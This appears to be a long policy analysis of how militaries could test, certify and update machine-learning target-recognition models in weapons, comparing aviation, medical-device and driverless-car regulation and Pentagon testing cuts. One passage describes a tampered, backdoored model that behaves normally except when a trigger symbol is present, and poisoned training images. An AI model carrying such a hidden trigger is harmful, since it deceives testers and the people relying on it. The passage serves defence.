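Testers can't qualify every version of a learning system before it flies, so they would have to approve the learning process itself or build checks into it. The FAA worries that such a system could learn something false, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than when it was approved. The agency may need new regulations for these systems, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

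The FAA allows manufacturers to collect data from flights, retrain a learned model and install the new version. Each version needs its own safety evidence, and the agency acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update. It wants the amount of testing to match the size of each revision, so that a small correction takes less work than a new model.

Aviation standards already include one finished product of machine learning. Older systems for avoiding midair collisions follow rules that engineers wrote around particular scenarios. The newest standards, ACAS X, instead use weighted risk models that engineers developed on the ground with machine learning. The aircraft carries the resulting models.

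The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its 2024 concept paper to models that developers train before approval and then freeze, and leaves learning in operation for later work. This limit fits EASA's demand for data that cover a model's whole domain, because a model that changed on every flight would need that evidence again each time.

The FAA plans to gain experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones before it approves more critical uses on airliners. It reasons that society accepts more risk from a small drone than from a scheduled passenger flight. An armed drone of the same size is dangerous even when it works as intended. An army could still follow a similar sequence by trying onboard learning first on unarmed reconnaissance drones, where a mistake produces a bad report instead of an attack.

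### What does the EU AI Act allow?

The European Union's AI Act covers AI products in general, with stricter requirements for those it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. It leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own regulators. Unlike EASA's paper, the Act allows for some high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, and has two rules for them.

One rule concerns feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors prevent it by treating the patient early. The record then shows a patient who triggered an alarm but never became ill. A model that learns from many such records could learn to treat those alarms as false and stop warning about similar patients. Developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing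 later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any loops that remain.

The other rule requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". But a change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the manufacturer set it out during the first assessment and described it in the technical file. This resembles the FDA's plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a manufacturer must define such changes. Afdideh and colleagues add that the EU has no equivalent yet to the FDA's procedure, and that makers of medical AI must also satisfy the EU's separate medical device law.

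The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems apply later. For AI inside medical devices, they were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Either way, a hospital buying such a device today cannot yet rely on these rules.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not require the maker of the example munition to prevent feedback loops or define changes in advance. A reusable drone that learned from its own attacks could easily have a feedback loop.

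### Do frozen medical models get worse?

A frozen model that stayed accurate for years would have little need of updates, but the evidence from hospitals on whether models do so is mixed and thin. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Otles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined a model that estimates which patients will catch an infection in hospital. It compared the model's results on records from 2019–20 with its live performance on 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021.

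Their main measure was the chance that the model scores a patient who becomes infected as higher risk than one who doesn't. It fell only from 0.778 to 0.767, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The accuracy of the risk estimates fell more clearly. The researchers traced most of the overall gap to differences in how the hospital's computers extracted and prepared the data, and much less to changes in patients or treatment. Testers of the munition should therefore use images that have passed through its own camera and software, because a model can do worse in use even if the tanks look the same.

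A hospital's patients can also change suddenly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, because within weeks the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Freezing the model did not prevent this. The hospital was protected because staff were watching the alerts and could turn them off.

Nobody knows how common such failures are. Afdideh and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues' review of 943 adverse events that the FDA recorded for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The reporting system is built around individual incidents, so a gradual decline in accuracy may go unreported. If a model's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 percent over three years, doctors may see only missed diagnoses that seem unrelated.

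Hospitals could instead look for changes in the data a model receives. Afdideh and colleagues tested a detector that compares 34 patient measurements in a new batch with those from an earlier group. At its preset threshold, it raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital, but it detected every batch from a different hospital only when each contained at least 500 patients.

This was a proof of concept on stored records. The detector also checks only the inputs, so it can miss a change in what the same measurements indicate. An army could try the method on its munitions, but it would need several hundred recordings from recent flights, and most flights destroy the munition.

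Afdideh and colleagues also simulated a case in which corrupted data ruined a retrained model while the version already in use was failing on the same data. The new version's sensitivity fell to 43 percent, so their system rejected it and raised an alarm about the old one. An army could face the same problem if the enemy introduced a new disguise and the first retrained model was worse than the old one. A plan for updates should state what happens when no version is good enough. For the munition, that might mean keeping it in the depot or launching it only where no civilians live.

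### What can Waymo do that an army can't?

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in a vehicle must issue a recall even if the remedy is only new software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 driverless taxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo owns its taxis and stays in contact with them, so it could install the correction remotely without calling them in. It issued further software recalls in 2026.

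Most of Abbott's pacemaker patients, by contrast, did not get the update, which clinic staff had to install at an appointment. A taxi fleet has one owner, who can update the cars without the passengers' permission. Waymo also has sensor recordings from its cars, so its engineers can replay a mistake and check whether a new version avoids it. If no correction is ready, Waymo can keep the cars off certain roads or stop the service.

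A remote update may not fix a fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after the company updated them. The district discovered this quickly because the cars were still in daily use around people who could report them.

An army has some of Waymo's powers over the munitions in its depots, but none over a munition in flight.

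### What could an army borrow?

Approving changes in advance would be the most useful civilian practice to copy. If officials approved an update plan along with the weapon, in peacetime, updates that followed the plan could go ahead without another senior review under Directive 3000.09.

The pass marks should depend on the type of mistake. For example, the plan might let the new version recognise up to 2 percentage points fewer of the tanks in the original test, in return for better results on caged tanks. For tractors, it could require 600 independent images that the old version classified correctly, and reject the new version if it mistakes even one for a tank. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes would support an upper limit of 0.5 percent on the rate of such new mistakes. Testers could run this check on recorded images in a few hours, without launching anything.

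The same plan could cover bounded adaptation but not open-ended onboard learning, because the munition would have to collect independent test images, compare versions and reject failures by itself, all within 20 minutes.

Keeping the test up to date would be harder. The Fibresolve test used patient records collected between 2005 and 2018, which are still usable because nobody alters how the disease looks to avoid diagnosis. The appearance of tanks does change, so a set of test images from 2021 would contain hardly any cages, and a new version of the model could get a perfect score while missing half the tanks now at the front. The army would need to add recent images and keep the old ones, since an enemy can also remove a cage.

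The army would also have trouble checking whether its model was right. Surgeons had taken tissue samples from 94.7 percent of the Fibresolve patients, so the researchers could be fairly sure who had the disease. After a strike, the army may have only a few seconds of distant video and a burnt wreck. Hospitals and taxi companies also hear about errors from patients, doctors and passengers, but a farmer whose tractor was hit by mistake may be across the front line and unable to report it.

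The FDA wants companies to publish a summary of the changes they plan to make and how they will test them, so that doctors know what to expect. An army could not be as open about its plans for the munition, because the enemy could learn from such a summary which disguises the next version is meant to recognise.

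## Can continuous testing replace one-time certification?

An update plan that officials approve in advance sets out which changes engineers may make, but somebody still has to notice that a model is failing and get a better one into the munitions in time. For this, the Pentagon proposes continuous testing, in which testers evaluate a system repeatedly during development and service and check every change before its release. It describes this approach in two non-binding guidebooks from 2025. In the one on autonomous systems, it recommends starting tests early, automating them and continuing them after fielding, and it considers monitoring in service crucial for AI models. In the one on AI-enabled systems, it also favours a continuum of testing over a series of separate events.

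### How would an update work?

Suppose the enemy starts welding a new type of cage onto its tanks, and the example munition no longer recognises them. The army would first have to collect evidence from the field. The Department of Defense recommends data logs, telemetry (measurements that a system sends back while it operates) and user feedback, but for this munition analysts would have only crews' reports and drone video.

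Next, the analysts have to detect the decline. If the munitions normally hit 60 percent of the time, the chance of two or fewer hits in ten strikes is only about 1 percent, so ten observed strikes could be enough to reveal a large drop. To find the cause, somebody would have to watch the video and notice the cages.

Engineers then retrain the model with images of caged tanks, setting some aside for testing. Testers use these along with regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook covers a framework from its Chief Digital and AI Office that divides testing into four areas: the model alone, the model inside the whole system, how people work with the system, and use in realistic operations. Automated tests of the munition's model might take a few hours. Flights to check the other areas could take weeks, so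 an army in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

After the tests, engineers update the safety argument, which the Department of Defense calls an assurance case. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the munition rarely attacks civilian vehicles", and divides it into smaller claims until testers can support each one with evidence. It also lists possible objections, called defeaters. One might be that no test image showed a tractor with a metal cab guard, which could resemble the cage on a tank. Retraining the model invalidates evidence from tests of the old model but not evidence that the timer works, so a good assurance case helps engineers decide which tests to repeat.

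The department also recommends code isolation, separating safety-critical software from the rest so that changes to the rest need only limited tests. This would save time when changing the munition's maintenance menu, but much less when introducing a new recognition model, because that model is itself safety-critical.

Finally, an official approves the release and crews load it. The department wants officials to document beforehand how much risk they will accept. Who has to approve a change depends on how far it departs from the weapon's original approval. The army also keeps the old version so that it can reverse the update (a rollback). A rollback would take as long as the loading did, unless the munition stores both versions and its crew can choose one before launch. Rolling back would help after a bad update, but the old model would still fail to recognise the new cages.

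### Changing an AI pilot between flights

Some of the fastest publicly recorded updates to military AI were made on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for tests. In December 2022 it made 12 flights in 16 days with AI pilots from two programmes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers sometimes switched between the two programmes' software in minutes, so that both could fly within hours of each other. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that one of the programmes changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight.

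The work has since become more ambitious. In 2026 a team combined an infrared sensor, additional hardware and another developer's autonomous software within three months, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. In July, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet.

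However, nobody had to approve any of these versions for combat, and an official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the aircraft's automatic safeguards were key to the fast pace. Such safeguards can't check whether a vehicle is a tank, so the X-62A is better evidence for rapid updates to steering than to target recognition.

### Retraining the Navy's mine hunters

Project AMMO is a closer match for the munition because it concerns recognition. The US Navy's underwater drones search for mines with sonar and cameras, and a model trained on one country's mines may not recognise another's. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, hired five companies to build tools for updating the models. According to the unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, the Navy needed to monitor models in use, retrieve their data, retrain them quickly and prepare them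 for particular hardware before validating and redeploying them.

According to Verdict, the unit said the time needed for an update had fallen from six months to a few days. ExecutiveBiz reports a 97 percent cut at an exercise in autumn 2023, which would reduce six months to between five and six days. Domino, one of the companies, claims in *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and installation on the drones from 6 months to 6 days. These figures agree fairly well, but all come from the office that ran the project or from a company that sells the software.

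The Navy has kept paying for it. Domino received $16.5 million in April 2025 (Axios, *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*, 2025) and a contract worth up to $99.7 million a year later. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026), a Domino executive says that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. The executive was describing what the software could do, not something the Navy had done.

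A Defense Innovation Unit official said the project had helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor, according to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*. The reduction in search time is more useful evidence than the update times, but it doesn't measure how many mines the retrained models miss or how many rocks they mistake for mines.

Unlike the munition's owner, the Navy usually gets its drones back with their recordings, and it can send a diver or another drone to check a suspected mine before anyone blows it up. It can therefore give engineers many correctly labelled images, including ones the model got wrong.

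### Threat libraries and Ukrainian drones

Air forces have updated the data in their electronic warfare equipment for decades. A radar warning receiver identifies an enemy radar by comparing its signal with a library of known signals. An entry might list a frequency between 9.2 and 9.4 gigahertz and a range of intervals between pulses. The receiver does not learn in flight, so when a new radar appears, specialists analyse recordings of it, write an entry, test the new library on the real equipment and send it to the squadrons.

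Updating a radar library is a good precedent for updating AI models between missions, but a library is easier to test than a neural network. An engineer who adds a radar to the library can identify which existing entries overlap with it and focus on testing those. Retraining can change any of a neural network's answers, so testers have to repeat many more tests.

Threat libraries also lack some radar settings, because armies keep them secret until a war starts so that no enemy can record them in peacetime. In 2022, American F-35s flying near Ukraine failed to identify a Russian air-defence system that their pilots knew was there. The system may have been using a secret setting, but the aircraft could at least bring recordings home.

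Ukraine's drone units have gone further and moved much of the updating close to the front. Patt's figures suggest that this helps, but little is known about how the units test new versions. Some presumably learn whether an update works by using it, since other drones often film the results. If a new version misses tanks, the unit loses a few cheap drones, but if it mistakes cars for tanks, it may hit civilians before the unit discovers the error.

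### What is a faster update worth?

Let T be the number of weeks between new countermeasures and L the number of weeks from the appearance of a countermeasure to the arrival of an update that defeats it. If L is no longer than T, the share of time for which the model is outdated is

outdated share = L / T

If a new countermeasure appears every eight weeks, a model that takes six weeks to update is outdated 75 percent of the time. Shortening the update to two weeks reduces that to 25 percent. If updates take eight weeks or more, the model is always outdated.

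Real countermeasures arrive irregularly. If they appear at random, on average every T = 8 weeks, and each update still takes L weeks, the model is outdated for a share 1 − e^(−L/T) of the time. This share is 53 percent for a six-week update and 22 percent for a two-week one. Both are lower than under a regular schedule because several countermeasures sometimes arrive close together, while the model is already outdated, and leave longer quiet periods in between.

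An outdated model can also still be useful. In the earlier example, the munition's hit rate fell from 60 to 20 percent when the enemy found a countermeasure. With the regular eight-week schedule, an army that fires 10,000 munitions at a steady rate would get 3,000 hits if updates take six weeks and 5,000 if they take two.

The army could save time at every step. These durations are invented for illustration.

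| Step | Six-week update | Two-week update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem and collect images | 10 days | 4 days |
| Label the images and retrain | 5 days | 2 days |
| Test | 14 days | 4 days |
| Update the safety argument and approve | 6 days | 1 day |
| Load the first munitions | 7 days | 3 days |

Testing takes the longest, so shortening it is the obvious way to save time. If testers made 30 live flights instead of 300, testing would take three and a half days instead of 14. With nothing else changed, the update would take four and a half weeks, and the army would get 3,750 hits instead of 3,000.

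The shorter test is more likely to miss a fault. A fault that ruins 2 percent of flights has a 0.2 percent chance of escaping notice in 300 flights, but a 55 percent chance in 30. If the fault remained uncorrected throughout, it would waste about 200 of the 10,000 munitions, which would otherwise have made about 75 hits. The shorter test is worth it in this case because the army gains 750 hits and risks losing 75.

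But if the munition attacks a tractor in those 2 percent of flights, the same shortcut risks about 200 attacks on civilian vehicles. So it makes sense to shorten the tests of how well the munition hits tanks and keep the full tests of what it leaves alone. Many of those full tests can run overnight on recorded images. Live flights would still be needed to find faults that appear only in the air, such as a model that runs too slowly on the munition's chip.

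### Munitions that never come back

A rise in unintended engagements is harder to notice than a fall in the hit rate. Suppose the army launches 110 munitions a day and sees the results of one strike in ten, or 11 a day. A new version raises the share of strikes that hit a civilian vehicle from 0.1 to 1 percent. Analysts would then expect three such cases in 300 observed strikes instead of 0.3, but it would take about four weeks to observe 300 strikes. If the army released a new version every two weeks, it would replace this one before anybody could be confident that something was wrong.

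Frequent releases leave less evidence about each version. After eight weeks of use, the army would have 616 observed results. If none involved a civilian vehicle, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.5 percent. After two weeks it would have 154 results, and the limit would be about 2 percent. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its AI guidebook that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. An army should be able to release an update within two weeks, but it shouldn't do so every two weeks without a good reason.

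Crews don't have to reload the whole stock at once, so loading is less of an obstacle than it first appears. At 15 minutes per munition, four crews can load the 110 munitions that units will fire the next day. The rest of the stock would contain several versions of the model, so the army would need careful records. If commanders suddenly wanted 2,000 munitions in one night, most would carry an old model.

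Any way of loading updates also gives an enemy a way to tamper with the munitions. A tampered model could recognise tanks normally unless they had a certain symbol on the turret, and it would pass every test that didn't include the symbol. Designers can make the munition accept only files with a valid digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the army signed it. A signature doesn't help if the enemy has corrupted the training images or stolen the signing key. Updating by cable in a guarded depot is slower than updating by radio but harder to attack. Crews could also update a few hundred munitions and wait for some results before updating the rest.

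The risks from small updates also accumulate. If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, updating every two weeks has a 23 percent chance of introducing at least one over a year's 26 updates. Updating every eight weeks lowers the chance to about 6 percent. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one, as the FDA expects of medical devices, would catch some gradual losses in performance, but only those the tests measure.

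Somebody also has to examine the weapon as a whole. The Department of Defense describes an uncrewed aircraft, flown by a neural network, that had already passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. Before a first series of flight tests, experts examined how the aircraft, its software and the people around it could interact in dangerous ways. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the software and a human, and these findings led to 49 changes to the test procedures. This example doesn't involve years of updates, but a weapon that has changed 26 times since anybody examined it as a whole seems at least as likely to contain undiscovered problems.

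### Does the Pentagon's new software policy cover weapons?

The Department of Defense admitted in its 2025 guidebook that policy did not always support continuous testing. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) partly changed that when it took effect on 8 September. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

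The instruction appears to cover weapons, because it applies to "all software throughout its lifecycle", including firmware and embedded systems (software built into a device, such as the example munition). Early research and prototypes are exempt until they enter acquisition or operational use. Military organisations can also ask for exceptions.

The Department of War wants developers to treat software as "never done" and test it continuously instead of only as a final step. For every AI-enabled capability, the responsible organisation must set measurable benchmarks, check that performance is satisfactory before deployment and monitor the benchmarks continuously during operation. Software must also be able to roll back or recover, and testers must look for ways to attack the system that builds and delivers updates. As with Directive 3000.09, the example munition can comply with the monitoring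 rule only if the rule applies to the whole stock.

Some of the rules suit ordinary code better than neural networks. One requires a person to review and approve changes that AI makes to safety-critical functions. This works when the change is a hundred lines of code that a programmer can read. Nobody can judge a retrained model by reading five million parameters, so if officials applied the rule to retrained models, the reviewer would have to examine the training data and test results instead.

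The instruction doesn't cite Directive 3000.09 or the 2024 manual on testing AI. It tells organisations to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level", whereas the directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon whose algorithms or targets have changed substantially. Nothing in the instruction waives that approval, but a programme office might take it as permission to release a model for new targets on its own authority. The Pentagon could prevent this by adding one sentence saying that the approval is still required.

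Contracts could also slow updates. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's process for buying software can cope with AI whose data and models keep changing. The new instruction makes that process the preferred one for all Pentagon software purchases. A contract that pays for one finished model would give the developer little reason to keep a team ready to update it.

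### Certification in smaller steps

Even the new instruction requires formal evidence for fielding decisions and keeps operational tests in realistic conditions. Continuous testing therefore repeats certification in smaller steps rather than replacing it. Each munition still flies with one fixed model, and its commander has only the evidence that exists for that model at launch. With continuous testing, that evidence can be a few weeks old instead of ten years old.

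The first certification still has to be thorough, because regression testing can only repeat existing tests and later versions need a sound baseline for comparison. If the original testers never included tractors, 26 rounds of regression tests would not include them either.

An army could combine the two approaches by adding checks to a pre-approved update plan. It could require a new review of the whole weapon every year or after every six updates, whichever comes first. Each version's approval could also expire after six months unless testers had tried it on recent images. This would help close the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves for models that become outdated. In peacetime, the recent images would have to come from intelligence on foreign armies' vehicles. If nobody had time to run the tests, the munitions would stay in the depot until somebody ran them or a commander decided in writing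 to use the munitions anyway.

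## Are there enough independent testers?

A yearly review of the whole weapon is useful only if the reviewers have time to do it and can report problems to people who want the weapon. In the Pentagon, much of that job falls to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the 2024 testing manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30.

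### What does the office do?

A weapon goes through several kinds of test. In developmental tests, often run by the manufacturer, engineers check prototypes against a specification. In operational tests, testers use production weapons in realistic conditions. The law bars the manufacturer from taking part in these, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight explains in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Live-fire tests measure how well a weapon destroys its target or survives a hit.

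The armed services run most of the operational tests. DOT&E decides whether their test plans are good enough, checks that the plans were followed and evaluates the results. It reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the service that wants the weapon. In many cases the Pentagon can't decide to build more than about a tenth of the planned total until Congress has the report. But DOT&E can't stop a purchase, and the secretary can approve full production of a weapon with serious defects, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

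According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems that year and found four of them effective. These are small numbers, but the share over the previous nine years was only 53 percent. The office considered testing fully adequate for 16 of 26 systems. One of its complaints about the others was that the tested system did not represent the fielded one, which could easily happen with a munition whose model changes every few weeks.

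Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress added live-fire testing in 1986. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, had struggled for years to get the Army's approval to fire real antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition, and needing that approval meant he wasn't very independent of the service whose vehicle he was testing.

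### What did Hegseth cut?

In the Department of Defense order *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

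Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, including military staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that 106 of the 126 civilian posts had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office also lost an estimated 100 to 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Many were specialists from outside research organisations, so the loss of expertise went beyond the civilian posts.

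Efficiency may not have been the only motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence system had partly triggered the decision.

The office has since regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026, but figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show that the recovery was uneven. The group that assesses cyber security went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9. The group for land warfare, which would presumably handle an army's loitering munition, went from 19 to 4 and then to 5. The office also closed a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies.

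### How many programmes did it drop?

GAO counted 265 programmes on the office's oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a net fall of 92. Other published figures measure something else. POGO reports a fall of 99, from 251 to 152, but counts only programmes under operational testing. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* gives 272 programmes before the cuts. Breaking Defense's account could be read as saying that the office removed 90 programmes from a list of 173, but 173 is the number that remained.

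Some of the 92 had finished testing, some had been cancelled, and some had merged with programmes that stayed on the list. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. For example, it stopped overseeing operational testing of the Army's new XM7 rifle but continued to oversee live-fire testing. In an earlier report, the office itself had said that the rifle and its electronic sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

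Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff have more to do. There were about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cut, 5.8 at the lowest point and 3.8 with 45 posts. These ratios leave out the contractors, so the real increase was probably larger.

The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO's auditors much the same. They said they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the officers pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which made Excalibur nearly useless in Ukraine. When the contractors stopped work, the office also lost proper access to test data for about two months.

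The officers, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back, warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed, but this is weak reassurance so soon after the cut, because the warning is about faults that nobody has documented.

The example munition might not have been on the office's oversight list anyway. A programme is listed if it is very expensive, attracts strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical capability. A cheap munition could meet none of these criteria. It might also go through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts. The munition would still need the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, but the service buying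 it would do most of the checking itself.

### Were the testers redundant?

The Pentagon argued that the cut removed duplication, returned the office to the role Congress gave it and placed more trust in the services. This argument has some merit, because the services have their own operational testers, who would still fly the munition and count the hits. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He considers its work valuable but burdensome.

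Hegseth made a broader argument for speed in a November 2025 speech, saying the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious point for the munition, because a second reviewer who delays an update leaves troops with an outdated model.

But the argument is stronger for missed tanks than for attacks on tractors. An independent tester is most useful for finding attacks on civilian vehicles, because the service that wants the weapon suffers little from these attacks and has less reason to look for them.

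William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, said the office keeps people honest and doubted that the Air Force's own testers have enough influence to get problems fixed. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, put it more bluntly: "No testers, no failures." Both used to work in the system they were defending, but the Pentagon could have answered them by publishing the analysis behind the cut. Congress required a report on the cut's effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, and the office had not delivered one by May.

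Outsiders now have less evidence to judge by. The office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter to Hegseth. The law still requires it to give Congress an unclassified version. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the same dispute over promised savings and possible costly mistakes.

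### More weapons, less money for the office

For fiscal 2027, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for the test office, down from $336.1 million in 2026. The live-fire budget falls from $108.1 million to $11 million, and a $76.5 million line for test activities and analysis disappears. The total cut is $224 million, less than the $300 million saving Hegseth promised.

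The Pentagon is cutting some spending on tests, but its request for test science and technology, in a separate budget, rises from $1.7 billion to $3.8 billion. Better ranges and instruments would help, and DOT&E has asked for them, but they don't replace testers who can tell Congress that a weapon failed.

Spending on autonomous weapons would grow much faster. The budget line for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. For every $1,000 it requested for the group, the Pentagon requested about $2 for the test office, which also has to oversee ships, aircraft and the other programs on its list.

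Most of that growth may not happen. Only $1 billion of the group's request is ordinary annual spending, though that alone would be more than four times the 2026 figure. The other $53.6 billion depends on a separate law. None of the bills that defence committees had released by August addressed the Pentagon's wider $350 billion request for such money, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators criticise the reliance on one-time money but recommend about $92 billion more in annual spending than the Pentagon requested, for areas including munitions and drones.

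Congress does not appear to have settled the test office's 2027 budget by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 34 votes to 27 in June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The defence policy act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth say the Pentagon isn't meeting that requirement. The draft Senate policy act would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

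The Pentagon is also creating new organisations to buy and use these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) says that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for all uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to top leadership. On 30 September he announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials intend to nominate its commander by 7 January. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems and adapt them. The quoted mission doesn't mention testing. The services are also setting up careers in robotics, which could eventually supply some of the missing testers, but training them takes years.

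### Which approach suffers more from thin staffing?

If a model is certified once, independent testers do their work in a concentrated period before fielding. A short-staffed office can make programmes wait, and the delay is obvious. Continuous testing has no end point, and a busy tester can approve a later update after a quick look without anybody noticing.

If each of the 45 civilians works 230 days a year, the office has roughly 60 working days a year for each programme on its list, down from about 109 at the old staffing level. If an independent review of one model update takes three days, an update every eight weeks would need about 20 days a year, which the office could manage. An update every two weeks would need 78 days, more than the programme's whole share, leaving no time to review the weapon as a whole. Some of the 45 are also administrators, so the real limit is lower.

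A shortage of expertise may harm one-time certification more than continuous testing. If an overworked officer who knows mainly artillery approves a test plan that omits tractors, the omission lasts as long as the munition stays in service. With continuous testing, a better-informed colleague could add tractors the following year.

The office could stretch its staff by approving an update plan once and then auditing a few updates at random. Five audits a year would take 15 days. If a service cut corners on 13 of its 26 updates, five random audits would include at least one of them about 98 percent of the time, which would discourage habitual shortcuts. But a single bad update would have only a 19 percent chance of being audited, so the service's own testers would still have to be good.

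In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to move toward continuous testing and made 13 recommendations, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, but by August 2026 it had acted on none, according to the letter to Hegseth.

### What can software take over?

Automation could take over much of the repetitive work, such as regression tests on recorded images. Current AI models could also draft reports and suggest missing tests. For example, if asked what else looks like a tank, a model might well suggest tractors. Automating this work could cut the review from three days to one, so 26 updates would fit into the time available.

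Even with simulation, people still have to collect new images, weld cages onto real tanks and fly the munition. DOT&E rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy in fiscal 2025, both because there were too few resources to check the simulations. An AI reviewer could also share the munition's blind spots, especially if engineers built both from the same pre-trained network.

Automated testing also depends on access to data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, manages the office's raw test data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. With an update every two weeks, another two-month interruption would span about four releases.

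Holding back an update also requires someone with enough authority to enforce the decision. Software can detect that a model mistook 12 tractors for tanks, but a general who needs the munitions that week may want to launch them anyway. The office's deputy directors used to rank roughly equal to a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the deputies' work to action officers with no supervisory role. The director told GAO about plans to make the new deputies supervisors, but at a lower rank than their predecessors.
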